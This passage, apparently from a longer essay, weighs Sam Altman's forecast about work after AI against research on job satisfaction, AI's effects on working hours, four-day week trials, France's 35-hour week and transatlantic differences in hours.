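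Some differences between occupations fit this objection. According to Shortform, Csikszentmihalyi's research found that blue-collar workers were apathetic during 23% of their time at work, compared with 11% for managers. But managers were apathetic during 61% of their leisure time, compared with 46% for blue-collar workers. Managers may therefore enjoy work more than blue-collar workers do and gain less from time off.

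Other results do not fit it. Biskup and colleagues compared how people felt at work with how they felt elsewhere, and found no clear sign that the comparison was more favorable to work for people in jobs requiring more training than for those in simpler jobs. This was a weak test, since only 12 to 14 studies had suitable data and most of those mixed several occupations. In the Mappiness data, work lowered happiness by about three points less in households with incomes under £12,000 a year than in those with middling incomes, and above that level income made little difference. Bryson and MacKerron suggest that poorer people may value each pound more, or may enjoy their free time less.

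These studies compare each person's work with the same person's free time, so an architect may still be happier than a warehouse worker both at work and at home. But the gap between work and free time affects whether either would like a longer weekend, and it does not seem much smaller in better jobs. Mappiness users had household incomes around twice the British norm, and they still ranked work just above being sick in bed. This is a more serious problem for Altman than the one TechSpot raised, because it suggests that many people in good jobs would also rather be doing something else.

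How employers treat people may matter more than the occupation. Kamerāde and colleagues found that job satisfaction had a clear effect on workers' mental health, but hourly pay and occupational class did not. Co-author Senhu Wang told Medical Xpress (2019) that insecure jobs, and jobs where employers disrespect staff, do not bring the same benefits.

Altman could reply that AI will take over the dull parts of jobs and leave people free to create things. The German employees were a little happier during the main tasks of their jobs (4.98) than during routine ones (4.75), but they were much happier during creative hobbies (5.68). If AI made paid work feel like a creative hobby, people might well want long hours of it. If AI removed only the routine tasks, work would still be less enjoyable than active leisure.

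### What would show that people are "secretly" happy?

Altman expects people to complain, so complaints are not evidence against his prediction. To test it, researchers would need another sign of how people feel.

If Altman means that people hide their happiness from others, they should be willing to admit it privately. But Mappiness users, who were answering an app rather than a boss or coworker, reported being less happy at work. If he means that people fail to notice how much they enjoy work, the best evidence is that they rate it lower a day later than they do at the time, but the difference is small and depends on which studies researchers include.

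Bodily measurements don't rely on people to report their feelings honestly, but they may not distinguish enjoyment from stress. Bryson and MacKerron cite research that links changes in people's happiness over the working day to hormones, inflammation and heart activity. But flow resembles stress in some ways, and Engeser and Baumann note that measurements of the stress hormone cortisol support the comparison. A high cortisol reading could come from a surgeon absorbed in an operation or from a clerk who is falling behind.

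A better test would be to give randomly chosen workplaces a four-day week at full pay, then ask everyone how they feel at random moments during the week, including Fridays and weekends. If people are secretly happy with long hours, those with the shorter week should feel no better overall, even if they say they prefer it. The surveys would have to continue for a year or more, because the pleasure of a new day off might fade, as the pleasure of receiving $1,000 a month did. Whole workplaces would have to change together so that nobody spent Friday worrying about a rival colleague who was still at work.

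## What has AI done to working hours so far?

AI saves many people time on particular tasks, but there is little sign that it has shortened their workweek. Researchers who measured hours directly have mostly found no change or longer hours, although many managers say AI has shortened their own day. Altman attributes long hours to what people want, so it matters how the saved time is used and who decides.

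### Where a saved hour can go

An insurance clerk who settles 80 claims in a 40-hour week could save one of those hours when AI begins to draft her letters.

| Use of the hour | What the clerk does | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| More output | Settles two more claims | Her employer, by setting targets |
| New tasks | Takes on complaints that another team used to handle | Her employer, or the clerk if she volunteers |
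| Checking AI's work | Looks for mistakes in the letters | Her employer sets the standard, but the number of mistakes sets the time |
| Better quality | Phones a customer to explain a refusal | The clerk, if nobody is counting her calls |
| Hidden breaks | Reads the news until five | The clerk, for as long as nobody notices |
| Shorter hours | Goes home at four | Her employer, through her contract |

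A worker's week gets shorter only if she goes home early. A hidden break gives her some free time but keeps her at her desk. She can't easily trade it for leaving early, because she would have to tell her manager that she had run out of work, and the manager might well give her more.

Most people who save time by using AI say they spend it on more work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Of those who used chatbots, 85% put saved time into other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same task, which may have improved its quality, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure.

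Employers often don't tell workers what to do with the time AI saves them. The consulting firm BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets, and 66% of the office staff it asked about saved time said they got little or no guidance on how to use it. Workers may therefore have more say over that time than their contracts suggest, at least until their employers raise their targets.

### Hours in records and diaries

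Humlum and Vestergaard also had monthly records of each worker's hours and pay up to December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupations and found that the gap between the two groups did not change after the release. The estimates rule out an average effect on hours of more than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits showed no change.

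In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. If users had taken all of it as time off, the records would probably have shown a drop in hours. Users did not earn more on average either, although rising wants may have made them eager for more money and most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year.

The comparison would not show a change that affected users and nonusers alike. But the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark, which makes a large hidden change less likely. Official records may also leave out the time a teacher spends asking a chatbot for lesson ideas after dinner.

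Diaries can catch that kind of work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used an official American survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps, with data on 124,385 people outside the technology industry between 2004 and 2023. The researchers ranked each occupation by how much ChatGPT could help with its tasks, then compared 2022 with 2023. Weekly work rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and leisure fell by about as much.

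That is a very large effect for a product that had been available for a year. The diaries don't record who used AI, but if a third of the people in the more exposed occupation had used ChatGPT and nobody in the other had, each user would have had to work about 11 hours a week longer to produce that effect. Pressure on nonusers might explain some of the increase, but so might anything else that lengthened working hours in those jobs in 2023.

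Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect over the whole 20 years. The same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours once they allowed for lasting differences between occupations. For this test, they had an AI model compare job descriptions with about 9,000 influential AI patents. The patents cover features such as Microsoft's auto-completion and Apple's touch-screen gestures, so they may have partly measured the spread of computers and phones.

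The Danish study is better evidence about chatbots because Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used them, but the American study offers more clues about why technology might lengthen the workweek. Hourly pay was higher in occupations where AI makes workers more productive, which gives people a reason to work more. But hours also increased more where a few employers dominated local hiring, leaving workers with less power to refuse. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more during the pandemic in occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring tools. These tools can show employers when people log off, so workers who want more free time may still feel pressure to keep working.

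### Leisure that stays at work

A Korean survey suggests that people take some of the gain from AI as leisure when they can. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked about total hours at work and hours of actual work, excluding breaks and idle time. They also asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much of it workers got done.

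People who had used AI in the previous week spent an average of 3.8% less time working, which would be about an hour and a half out of 40 hours of active work. Roughly half of them saved almost no time, while a few saved more than a fifth of their time and others took longer than before. Data analysis and problem-solving sped up by nearly 12%, but handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that tended to take longer.

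Workers who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Their figures suggest a more mixed result. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, so some of the saved time probably went into other tasks.

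Very few Danes, by contrast, said they used the time for breaks. The countries may differ, but the questions also differed. Danish workers had to say outright that they were taking it easier, while Koreans only had to report their hours and output. People may find the second kind of question easier to answer honestly.

Korean AI users who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output. With the working day fixed and nobody claiming the time they saved, at least some workers seem to have preferred a rest to another task. This counts somewhat against Altman's prediction that people will be much busier, but it does not contradict his forecast about the workweek, since they were still at work.

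### More work in the same hours

Staff at a technology company in the United States used AI to do more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, observed the 200-person company for eight months and did more than 40 interviews. She and Aruna Ranganathan described the results in Harvard Business Review in 2026. Laura Counts, who interviewed Ye for the university, reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

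Ye saw three forms of work intensification, which means more tasks or a faster pace in the same time, or work that spreads into breaks and evenings. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI over lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by letting an AI system run in the background while they were in a meeting.

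Of the evidence so far, Ye's study comes closest to what Altman described. People attempted more because AI let them do new things, and they often enjoyed it. They described momentum while using the tools, but said they felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Altman would expect both the enjoyment and the complaints. Ye takes the complaints more seriously than he does, because extra effort gradually becomes the standard people have to meet, and tired people make more mistakes. Her study covers one company whose staff had ready access to AI tools. In the interview, she doesn't give a count of their hours or say how a similar company without AI would have fared.

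Some of the extra work comes from AI's mistakes. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reports in *Beyond Productivity* (2026) that 85% of employees save time with AI, but that nearly 40% of the saved time goes on reviewing, correcting and redoing its output. At that rate, the insurance clerk would lose about 24 minutes of each hour she saved. The respondents were 3,200 active AI users at companies with revenue of at least $100 million, so the figure may not apply to small firms or occasional users. A software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that checking plausible but faulty AI code took longer than writing the feature would have. Other participants said AI made their work easier.

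AI can also create work for people who don't use it. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported that chatbots had created new tasks for them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Of all the new AI-related tasks Danish workers described, 35% involved checking quality or dealing with ethics and compliance.

ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks what employees do on their computers, has the largest dataset on the pace of work. In *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the company analyzed 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees between 2023 and 2025. The average workday shrank by nine minutes to eight hours and 44 minutes. But productive time on Saturdays rose by 46%, to more than four and a half hours, presumably counting only people who worked that day. Employees also spent more time collaborating and switching between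 tasks.

ActivTrak's most striking figures come from a much smaller group of 10,584 people, whose activity it compared for the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, time on chat rose by 145%, and every category of work rose by at least 27%. These increases are hard to take at face value, because even a 27% rise would stretch an eight-hour day made up entirely of those categories to more than ten hours. The categories may overlap or cover only part of the day, or people may have started using AI just as their jobs got busier.

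Weekend work may have other causes. In a 2026 survey by Owl Labs, a video-conferencing company, 74% of employees said they did some work on a typical Sunday. In *The 4-day workweek died at some point in the 2020s* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's chief executive says people may be making up for time they took off during the week. For example, a father might collect his children on Tuesday afternoon and answer email on Sunday without working more hours overall.

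### Managers who say their day is shorter

The clearest claim that AI has cut hours comes from a November 2026 study for monday.com, which sells work management software. The research firm Nielsen surveyed 1,701 leaders in seven countries. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 43% of the 350 British directors and senior managers surveyed said AI had shortened their working day, compared with 40% in the United States and 29% in France.

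The result is credible for some of these people, but it is weak evidence about their staff, who usually can't go home when they finish early. Ingham's report also omits how much shorter the day became, so the 43% could include people who save ten minutes a day. In the same survey, 44% of the British managers said they spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55% said that finding and testing good uses for AI took more effort than it saved. Speed had become more important in how they evaluated employees, according to 83%. Some managers may be using the time AI saves them to work less, while expecting their staff to use it to produce more.

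Both monday.com and ActivTrak sell employers products for managing work, so each has a commercial reason to publish findings about AI and working time. Their results still conflict, and we can't tell from those commercial interests which is right.

A shorter workweek usually requires changes to the organization as well as to how its staff work. A clerk who writes her letters faster still can't take Friday off if her phone line has to stay open until five that day. So far, few organizations have changed that much. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of American employees at organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026), 21% of leaders called AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive,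 compared with 13% of employees who don't manage anyone.

### Why the evidence may mislead

Averages across a whole workforce can hide what happens to heavy users, because most people still use AI lightly. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Daily use reached 44% in the technology industry and ranged from 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracked. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) found that 57% of employees spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. This is at most about five minutes a day, which is too little to explain much of a change in their hours.

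Estimates of how many employees use AI vary with who counts them and how. ActivTrak reported in March that 80% of employees used AI. In August its chief executive put the share at 43% (Farris, 2026, *ActivTrak CEO*) in a different sample, of 120,620 employees, whom the company had sorted by how they used AI. Only 2% had made it an integral part of their daily work.

People's estimates of the time they save vary even more. In BCG's survey, 42% of the office staff without management duties who used AI regularly said it saved them at least a full workday a week. If they were right, they could move to a four-day week without producing any less. The average saving was only 3% in Denmark and 3.8% in Korea. Part of the difference may be real, since BCG asked later, when the tools were better, and counted only regular users. But if so many people had freed a whole day, either output should have risen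 noticeably or many office workers should have a lot of idle time.

Workers may misjudge the effect of AI, for example by remembering that a report appeared in ten seconds but forgetting the half hour they spent correcting it. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared software developers' activity logs with their survey answers and found that the developers did not always notice changes in how they worked. Comparisons between groups in a survey can also mislead. Gallup found that 90% of people who used AI for seven or more purposes reported a productivity gain, compared with 45% of those who used it for one or two. But as Kemp (2026) points out in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, people who already find AI useful may look for more things to do with it.

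Gains that look large to individual users have been hard to find in companies' results. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, in which firms reported using AI widely but saw limited effects on employment or productivity. The size of the gains matters when judging Altman's forecast because a four-day week with the same output requires saving 12 minutes in every hour, and 3% is less than two minutes. Most people have not yet saved a day's worth of work a week, so the fact that they still work five days is weak evidence that they always want more.

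### When the savings are large

Most of these studies also describe older tools. The American diaries end in 2023, the Danish records in 2024 and the Korean survey in mid-2025. Since then, more people have begun using agents, AI systems that carry out longer tasks on their own. In BCG's 2026 survey, 30% of respondents said agents were part of how they worked, up from 13% a year earlier.

Software developers were among the first to use AI agents heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues review before the company adopts it. By the end of the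 study, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with practice. The extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues are confident that AI raised output but less sure by how much, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The company also paid for unlimited use, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

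Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment while automated tools took over much of the reviewing. The company did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before. But the number of completed pull requests does not account for the burden on reviewers, and it only roughly measures how much useful software the company produced.

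Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output. If they account for exactly a fifth, developers produced twice as much in 20% more days, or about two-thirds more per day. At that rate, they could have matched their old output in three days a week, but they seem to have worked slightly more days than before.

This supports Altman's forecast better than the small savings elsewhere, because the gain was large enough to shorten the week and the week did not get shorter. But the company had decided in advance how to use the gain, by setting a target for output and none for hours. Nobody offered the developers a three-day week at the same pay, so we can't tell from their longer hours whether they would have turned it down.

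## What happens when employers or governments shorten the week?

Altman treats a society's working hours as the sum of what its members want, but most employees take the hours that come with the job. An insurance clerk who would like to work 34 hours a week usually has to choose between a 40-hour job and a part-time one with worse prospects. She could look for an employer with a shorter week, but there may not be one nearby that needs clerks.

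Employers have practical reasons to fix hours. Colleagues need to be at work at the same time, and each employee brings some costs that don't depend on how long they work. Suppose an American company pays $10,000 a year toward each clerk's health insurance. It can cover 160 hours of work a week with four clerks working 40 hours each or five working 32. The fifth clerk adds $10,000 a year, plus the cost of training and a desk, even if the wage bill stays the same.

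In 2014 France introduced a minimum workweek of 24 hours, which affected 15% of jobs. *The Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time* (Carry, 2026) found that total hours fell at affected firms, and that men working longer hours replaced women who had worked part-time. Firms could have kept total hours the same by employing fewer people for longer weeks. Since they didn't, employers evidently care how many hours each person works, so they are unlikely to let staff choose their hours freely.

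The March 2025 version of *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, by Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, reports that more than two-thirds of full-time workers in a German survey wanted to work fewer hours, even if their pay fell in proportion. However, they did not want a drastic cut. The paper estimates that the best single limit for Germany would be 37 hours a week, about three hours below the current full-time average. It values the benefit at 0.6 to 1.2% of national income, with the largest gains for workers who are married, female, college-educated or well paid. Altman is therefore wrong if he thinks hours simply reflect what people want, but the hours people want are still far above a four-hour week.

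Unions and governments can shorten the week for many people at once, which helps if people, like Ana and Ben, want Fridays off only when their rivals take them too. Iceland's public sector tried this between 2015 and 2020. About 2,500 participants, from office staff to hospital workers, went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36, according to *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such trials. They reported less stress and more time with their families, and unions later negotiated shorter hours for much of the country's workforce.

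### How 40 hours became the American norm

The main American law on working hours, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, set a standard week of 44 hours, which fell to 40 by 1940 and has stayed there. The law allows longer weeks, but employers must pay covered workers one and a half times their usual rate for each extra hour, so the dental hygienist on $40 an hour earns $60 for her 41st. An employer who regularly needs 45 hours can offset some of the extra cost by offering a lower basic wage. Many salaried managers and professionals are exempt.

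Most of the fall in American hours came before the act. The full-time week fell from 62 hours in 1870 to about 48 in 1929, nearly two-thirds of the way to 40. The Depression then cut hours further, partly through government policy. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week, but it never became law. That July, according to the American Economic Association's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), the Roosevelt administration introduced the President's Reemployment Agreement, under which employers promised to limit hours so that more people could have jobs.

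*Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) found that employment rose by about 24% in the month after limits on the workweek took effect. Industries that had longer weeks before the limits raised hourly pay 9.4% faster than others, but their workers' weekly pay still fell behind, so existing workers helped pay for the new jobs. Employers could easily fill the missing hours because so many people were out of work. They might not be able to do so in a normal year.

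In 1938 production workers averaged about 34 hours a week, less than the new law allowed. The law may have mattered more later, when hours recovered after the Depression and the full-time week settled at around 40 hours instead of returning to 48.

A workweek that stays at 40 hours for half a century could reflect rising wants or a fixed norm, and we can't tell which from the national average alone. Productivity kept rising after 1940 and Americans took the gains as bigger houses and more cars, which Altman could cite as evidence of rising wants. But the overtime rule gave employers a reason to stop at 40 hours and none to go lower, and they built schedules, salaries and benefits around that number.

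### Trials with volunteers

*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, published by Fan, Schor and colleagues in July 2025, is the main study of the four-day week. The researchers surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States before and after a six-month trial. Employers agreed to cut hours by 20% without cutting pay. Before the trial, they looked for work they could drop, such as unnecessary meetings.

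*Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that employees worked about five fewer hours a week at companies that shortened the week. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. At 12 companies that did not shorten the week, neither hours nor well-being changed much. More than 90% of the organizations in the trial kept the new schedule. Most of the gains remained 12 months after the start, though job satisfaction had slipped back slightly.

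These results are evidence against the idea that workers are secretly happy with long hours. The trial comes closer than anything else to a proper test of Altman's claim, but it falls short in several ways.

The first weak point is the comparison with other companies. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* (2025) shows that the journal turned the study down in March 2024, largely because it had no such comparison. Fan and colleagues then recruited 12 American companies that had attended an information session about the trials but not joined. Their employees didn't know that the surveys had anything to do with a four-day week, which was a sensible precaution. But these employees made up only about a tenth of the people in the study, and most of the trials had taken place earlier. Companies that decided against a four-day week may also have problems that those that joined don't.

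The reviewers were also puzzled that some people in the trial had not reduced their hours at all. In reply, the researchers grouped everyone in the trial by how much their hours had changed, and compared each group with employees at the 12 other companies. The table shows how much more each group's scores changed than those of the comparison employees.

| Change in own weekly hours | Burnout | Job satisfaction | Mental health | Physical health |
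|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by eight or more | −0.72 | +1.39 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
| Fell by five to seven | −0.65 | +1.28 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
| Fell by one to four | −0.55 | +1.09 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| Stayed the same or rose | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.32 | +0.18 |

People who cut their hours the most gained the most, but those who did not cut them at all still got about 60% of the improvement in burnout and job satisfaction. They may have benefited from fewer pointless meetings and less tired colleagues, or squeezed their usual hours into four days and enjoyed the longer weekend. They may also have liked working for an employer that was trying to treat them well. Altman could argue that a better-run job matters more to people than a shorter week, though a company that keeps a five-day week has less reason to cut pointless meetings.

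Employees also had a motive to give cheerful answers, because they wanted to keep their day off. Fan and colleagues reply that people did not raise every score by the same amount. Satisfaction with their time rose by two points out of ten, while satisfaction with their relationships, finances and life as a whole rose by between 0.5 and 0.8. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though some answers could still be too optimistic. The researchers accept that studying companies that volunteered probably makes the benefits look larger than they would be elsewhere.

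### What the British pilot adds

*The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reports on 61 organizations with about 2,900 staff in the 2022 British pilot. The average week fell from 38 hours to 34, only about two-thirds of the way to 32. Most people worked less, but 15% worked more, and many still did some work on their day off, as Altman might have predicted.

When the pilot ended, 56 organizations kept the policy. Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024) found that at least 54 still had it a year later and at least 31 had made it permanent. Managers could have gone back to five days at any time, so few of them are likely to have seen output collapse.

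Output is harder to judge. Lewis and colleagues did not collect a common measure of productivity, because the organizations kept such different records. Only 23 supplied enough data to track revenue during the pilot, which rose by 1.4% on average. Another 24 compared the pilot with an earlier six months and reported a rise of 35%, but inflation and the recovery from the pandemic probably explain part of that. A company can also maintain its revenue while producing less, by raising prices or collecting on last year's contracts. The 2025 study doesn't measure output either, since it covers well-being and not company performance.

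If output did hold up, it may be partly because staff worked faster. In the pilot, 62% said their pace of work had increased, though average scores for work intensity barely changed. A shorter week may therefore leave people just as busy while they are at work, which is consistent with both Altman's prediction and his critics' views.

About two-thirds of the organizations had 25 employees or fewer, and many were marketing agencies, professional firms or charities. Nine others signed up but dropped out before the start, most often because they did not feel ready. Several managers hoped the four-day week would help them attract and keep staff. That advantage would shrink if every employer offered it, so we can't predict from the pilot how a national four-day week would affect recruitment.

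Portugal's experience shows that firms that volunteer to shorten the week may differ from those that don't. In the 1990s, many Portuguese firms moved toward a 40-hour week through agreements with unions, before a law imposed it on the rest. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2023) found that the firms that had held out were facing stronger demand for labor. Employment and output fell at these firms once the law forced them to cut hours, although higher productivity made up for some of the loss. A trial that included only the firms that cut hours voluntarily would have missed these effects.

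Fan told Dolan that the ideal study would assign companies to a four-day week at random, and that governments could offer incentives such as tax credits for taking part. The trials OpenAI proposed could meet this standard if the companies agreed to random assignment and shared their output figures.

### Would people trade the day off for a raise?

In the British pilot, 96% of staff preferred a four-day week. Lewis and colleagues asked these staff how much more money they would need in their next job to go back to five days, which bears directly on Altman's claim about rising wants.

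A raise of up to 25% would be enough for 46% of respondents to go from 32 hours to 40. Another 29% wanted between 26% and 50%, 8% wanted more than that, and 15% said no amount of money would persuade them. Since 40 hours is 25% more than 32, a 25% raise would keep their hourly pay the same. About half would therefore work the longer week for the same hourly pay or less.

This is a much more even split than the vote for four days at full pay. It gives Altman some support, since many people who loved their free Fridays would still work them at the going rate. But his forecast depends on people continuing to choose money as they get richer, and half of this group would already choose time. The choice was hypothetical, and someone with a real job offer might accept less. The respondents had also had six months of long weekends, which most workers deciding what to do with a raise have never tried.

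### France's 35-hour week

In 1998, France announced that it would cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 without reducing monthly pay. The change applied to firms with at least 20 workers in 2000 and to smaller ones in 2002, whether or not they had volunteered. The government hoped firms would hire unemployed people to cover the lost hours. It also reduced payroll taxes on low-paid workers for employers who shortened the week.

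*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the different deadlines to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. It checks that the two groups followed similar trends before the reform, then measures how far they had diverged by 2001, when only the larger firms had to comply.

Total hours at the larger firms fell by 6% relative to the smaller ones. Value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, fell by 1%. The number of jobs did not change. These are averages over every firm with the earlier deadline, including some that ignored it and some that would have shortened the week anyway to get the tax cut. At firms that switched because of the deadline, the estimates imply that hours fell by about 16% and value added by about 3%.

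The researchers estimate that productivity rose by 2%, but they use a broader measure than output per hour. If hours fall by 6% and value added by 1%, output per hour rises by about 5%. Part of that rise is automatic, because there is more machinery per hour worked, and part comes from firms' shift toward more skilled staff. The remaining 2% could come from better organization or harder work. *France's shorter working week raised productivity without adding jobs at firms* (Salvador, 2026) reports signs of both in the study's survey evidence.

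### Why the tax cuts matter

These results alone don't show whether a shorter week reduces employment, because French employers also received tax cuts. Paying 39 hours' wages for 35 hours' work raises the hourly cost of labor by 11.4%, but the tax cuts offset about 60% of the increase in hourly wages.

Carry and colleagues used differences between firms to separate the effect of shorter hours from that of the tax cuts. Firms with many full-time workers had more hours to cut, and firms with many low-paid workers got more tax relief. Employment fell by about 4% at firms that had many hours to cut but got little tax relief. The researchers then estimated what would have happened at all the larger firms without the tax cuts.

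| | Shorter week with tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | No change | −4% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |

Each job that the tax cuts saved cost the government about 63% of a year's gross wage. Even with this help, lower-skilled workers fared worse, while firms hired more managers and professionals. The estimates for the shorter week alone are less certain than those for the whole reform because they depend on assumptions about how the effects of the shorter week and the tax cuts combine. Results for local labor markets are similar, which makes it less likely that the lost jobs moved to other firms nearby.

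France did not get the extra jobs it wanted, and other countries have had similar results. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* examined five European reforms between 1995 and 2007 and found that hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment did not increase. The contrast with America in 1933 may be due to the Depression, when millions of people were out of work.

France did get shorter hours, however. Relative to the smaller firms, the larger ones moved about 28% of their jobs out of weeks longer than 37 hours, mostly to between 35 and 37 hours and the rest to shorter weeks. The law allowed overtime at a 25% premium, so workers who wanted more money could have kept their old hours if their employers had agreed. If rising wants always kept people working long hours, the law should have increased overtime pay more than it shortened the week.

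It is less clear whether French workers welcomed the change. A limit on hours can help people who work long hours only to keep up with others, and still annoy other workers. Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, used survey answers to test whether people had wanted a shorter week but could not get it individually. They found that women may have benefited in this way but men did not.

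France also cut hours before productivity had risen enough to offset the cost. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay would raise hourly labor costs by 25%, more than twice the French increase. Unless AI had already raised productivity by as much, a government would probably have to choose between subsidies and lost jobs.

### Why do Europeans work less than Americans?

In the early 1970s, working-age people in France and Germany did slightly more paid work than Americans, but by the mid-1990s they did much less. Human nature can hardly have changed in a generation on only one side of the Atlantic, so economists have looked for other explanations.

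In *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004), Edward Prescott attributed the difference in hours to taxes. He calculated that in the mid-1990s, taxes on earnings and spending took about 59% of what an extra hour of work produced in France and Germany, and about 40% in the United States. His model predicted that working-age Germans would average 19.5 hours of work a week and working-age Americans 24.6. The actual figures were 19.3 and 25.9.

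The argument depends on what governments do with the money. If a tax simply made people poorer, the income effect would push them to work more. But if the government returns the money as health care, pensions and schools, people can consume about as much as before, and only the reward for an extra hour falls. With σ at 1, the model from earlier then becomes

h^(1+1/φ) = (1−τ)/ψ,

where τ (tau) is the share of an extra hour's output that goes in tax. Raising τ from 40% to 59% shortens a 40-hour week to about 35 hours if φ is 0.5. If φ is 3, which is close to what Prescott assumed, the week falls to 30 hours. If it is 0.15, as the Swedish lottery results suggest, the week only falls to 38.

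*Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005), by Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote, attributes most of the gap in working hours between Americans and Europeans to unions and labor regulation. Its main objection to the tax explanation is that most studies of individual workers find that they respond too weakly to taxes to explain such a large gap. When European industries declined in the 1970s, unions campaigned for shorter hours to spread the remaining work around, and won longer vacations and earlier retirement. Americans worked about 46 weeks a year and the French about 40, a difference that looks more like the result of vacation rules than of individual workers' responses to taxes.

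They also suggested that time off is worth more when other people have it. A family gets more out of an August holiday when its friends are off too. If so, a union agreement could lead people it doesn't cover to work less, and whole countries could respond more strongly than individuals do. This could also support part of Prescott's case, since high taxes might make voters and unions push for shorter hours even if no worker would cut back alone. Countries with high taxes also tend to have strong unions, so comparing countries does not fully separate the two explanations.

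Whichever explanation is right, the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States is a problem for Altman's forecast. People in Paris compare themselves with their neighbors, want nicer apartments and like to be useful, as people in Chicago do, yet they ended up working far fewer hours. Taxes, unions and laws must therefore be able to reduce hours a good deal despite those motives. Still, Germany and France took much of the difference as vacations and retirement, and neither has come anywhere near a four-hour week.

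### Current bills and laws

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in March 2024. It would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting pay to match. A hygienist who earned $1,600 for 40 hours would have earned the same for 32, or $50 an hour. Keeping her at 40 hours would have meant paying $75 for each of the other eight, raising her weekly pay by 37.5% to $2,200. Her employer would therefore have had a strong reason to shorten her week to 32 hours.

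The bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It had no equivalent of the French tax cuts. To keep labor costs per unit of output from rising, productivity would have had to grow by about 5.7% a year over the four years, nearly three times the historical norm of 2%. If AI produced growth like that, employers would find a bill of this kind much easier to accept.

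In 2025, Spain's parliament blocked a proposal to cut the workweek from 40 hours to 37.5. Carry and colleagues note that the proposal came without a policy to offset employers' costs. In July 2026, they listed a Brazilian proposal as pending.

In 2026, Mexico decided to cut the workweek from 48 hours to 40 without cutting pay. The week will shorten by two hours each year from 2027, so Mexicans should reach 40 hours in 2030, 90 years after the United States. Colombia's 2021 law cuts the week from 48 hours to 42 in steps, with the last scheduled for July 2026. These are large changes for the people they cover, but they bring the week down to roughly what it has been in rich countries for decades. Of the 11 national cuts since 1983 that Carry and colleagues list, only the French one went below 38 hours.

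## Would people still be busy if AI could do most jobs?

All the changes in working hours described so far happened in economies that needed human workers. Altman's forecast is about a "post-superintelligence world" (a phrase Tangermann quotes), which may not need them.

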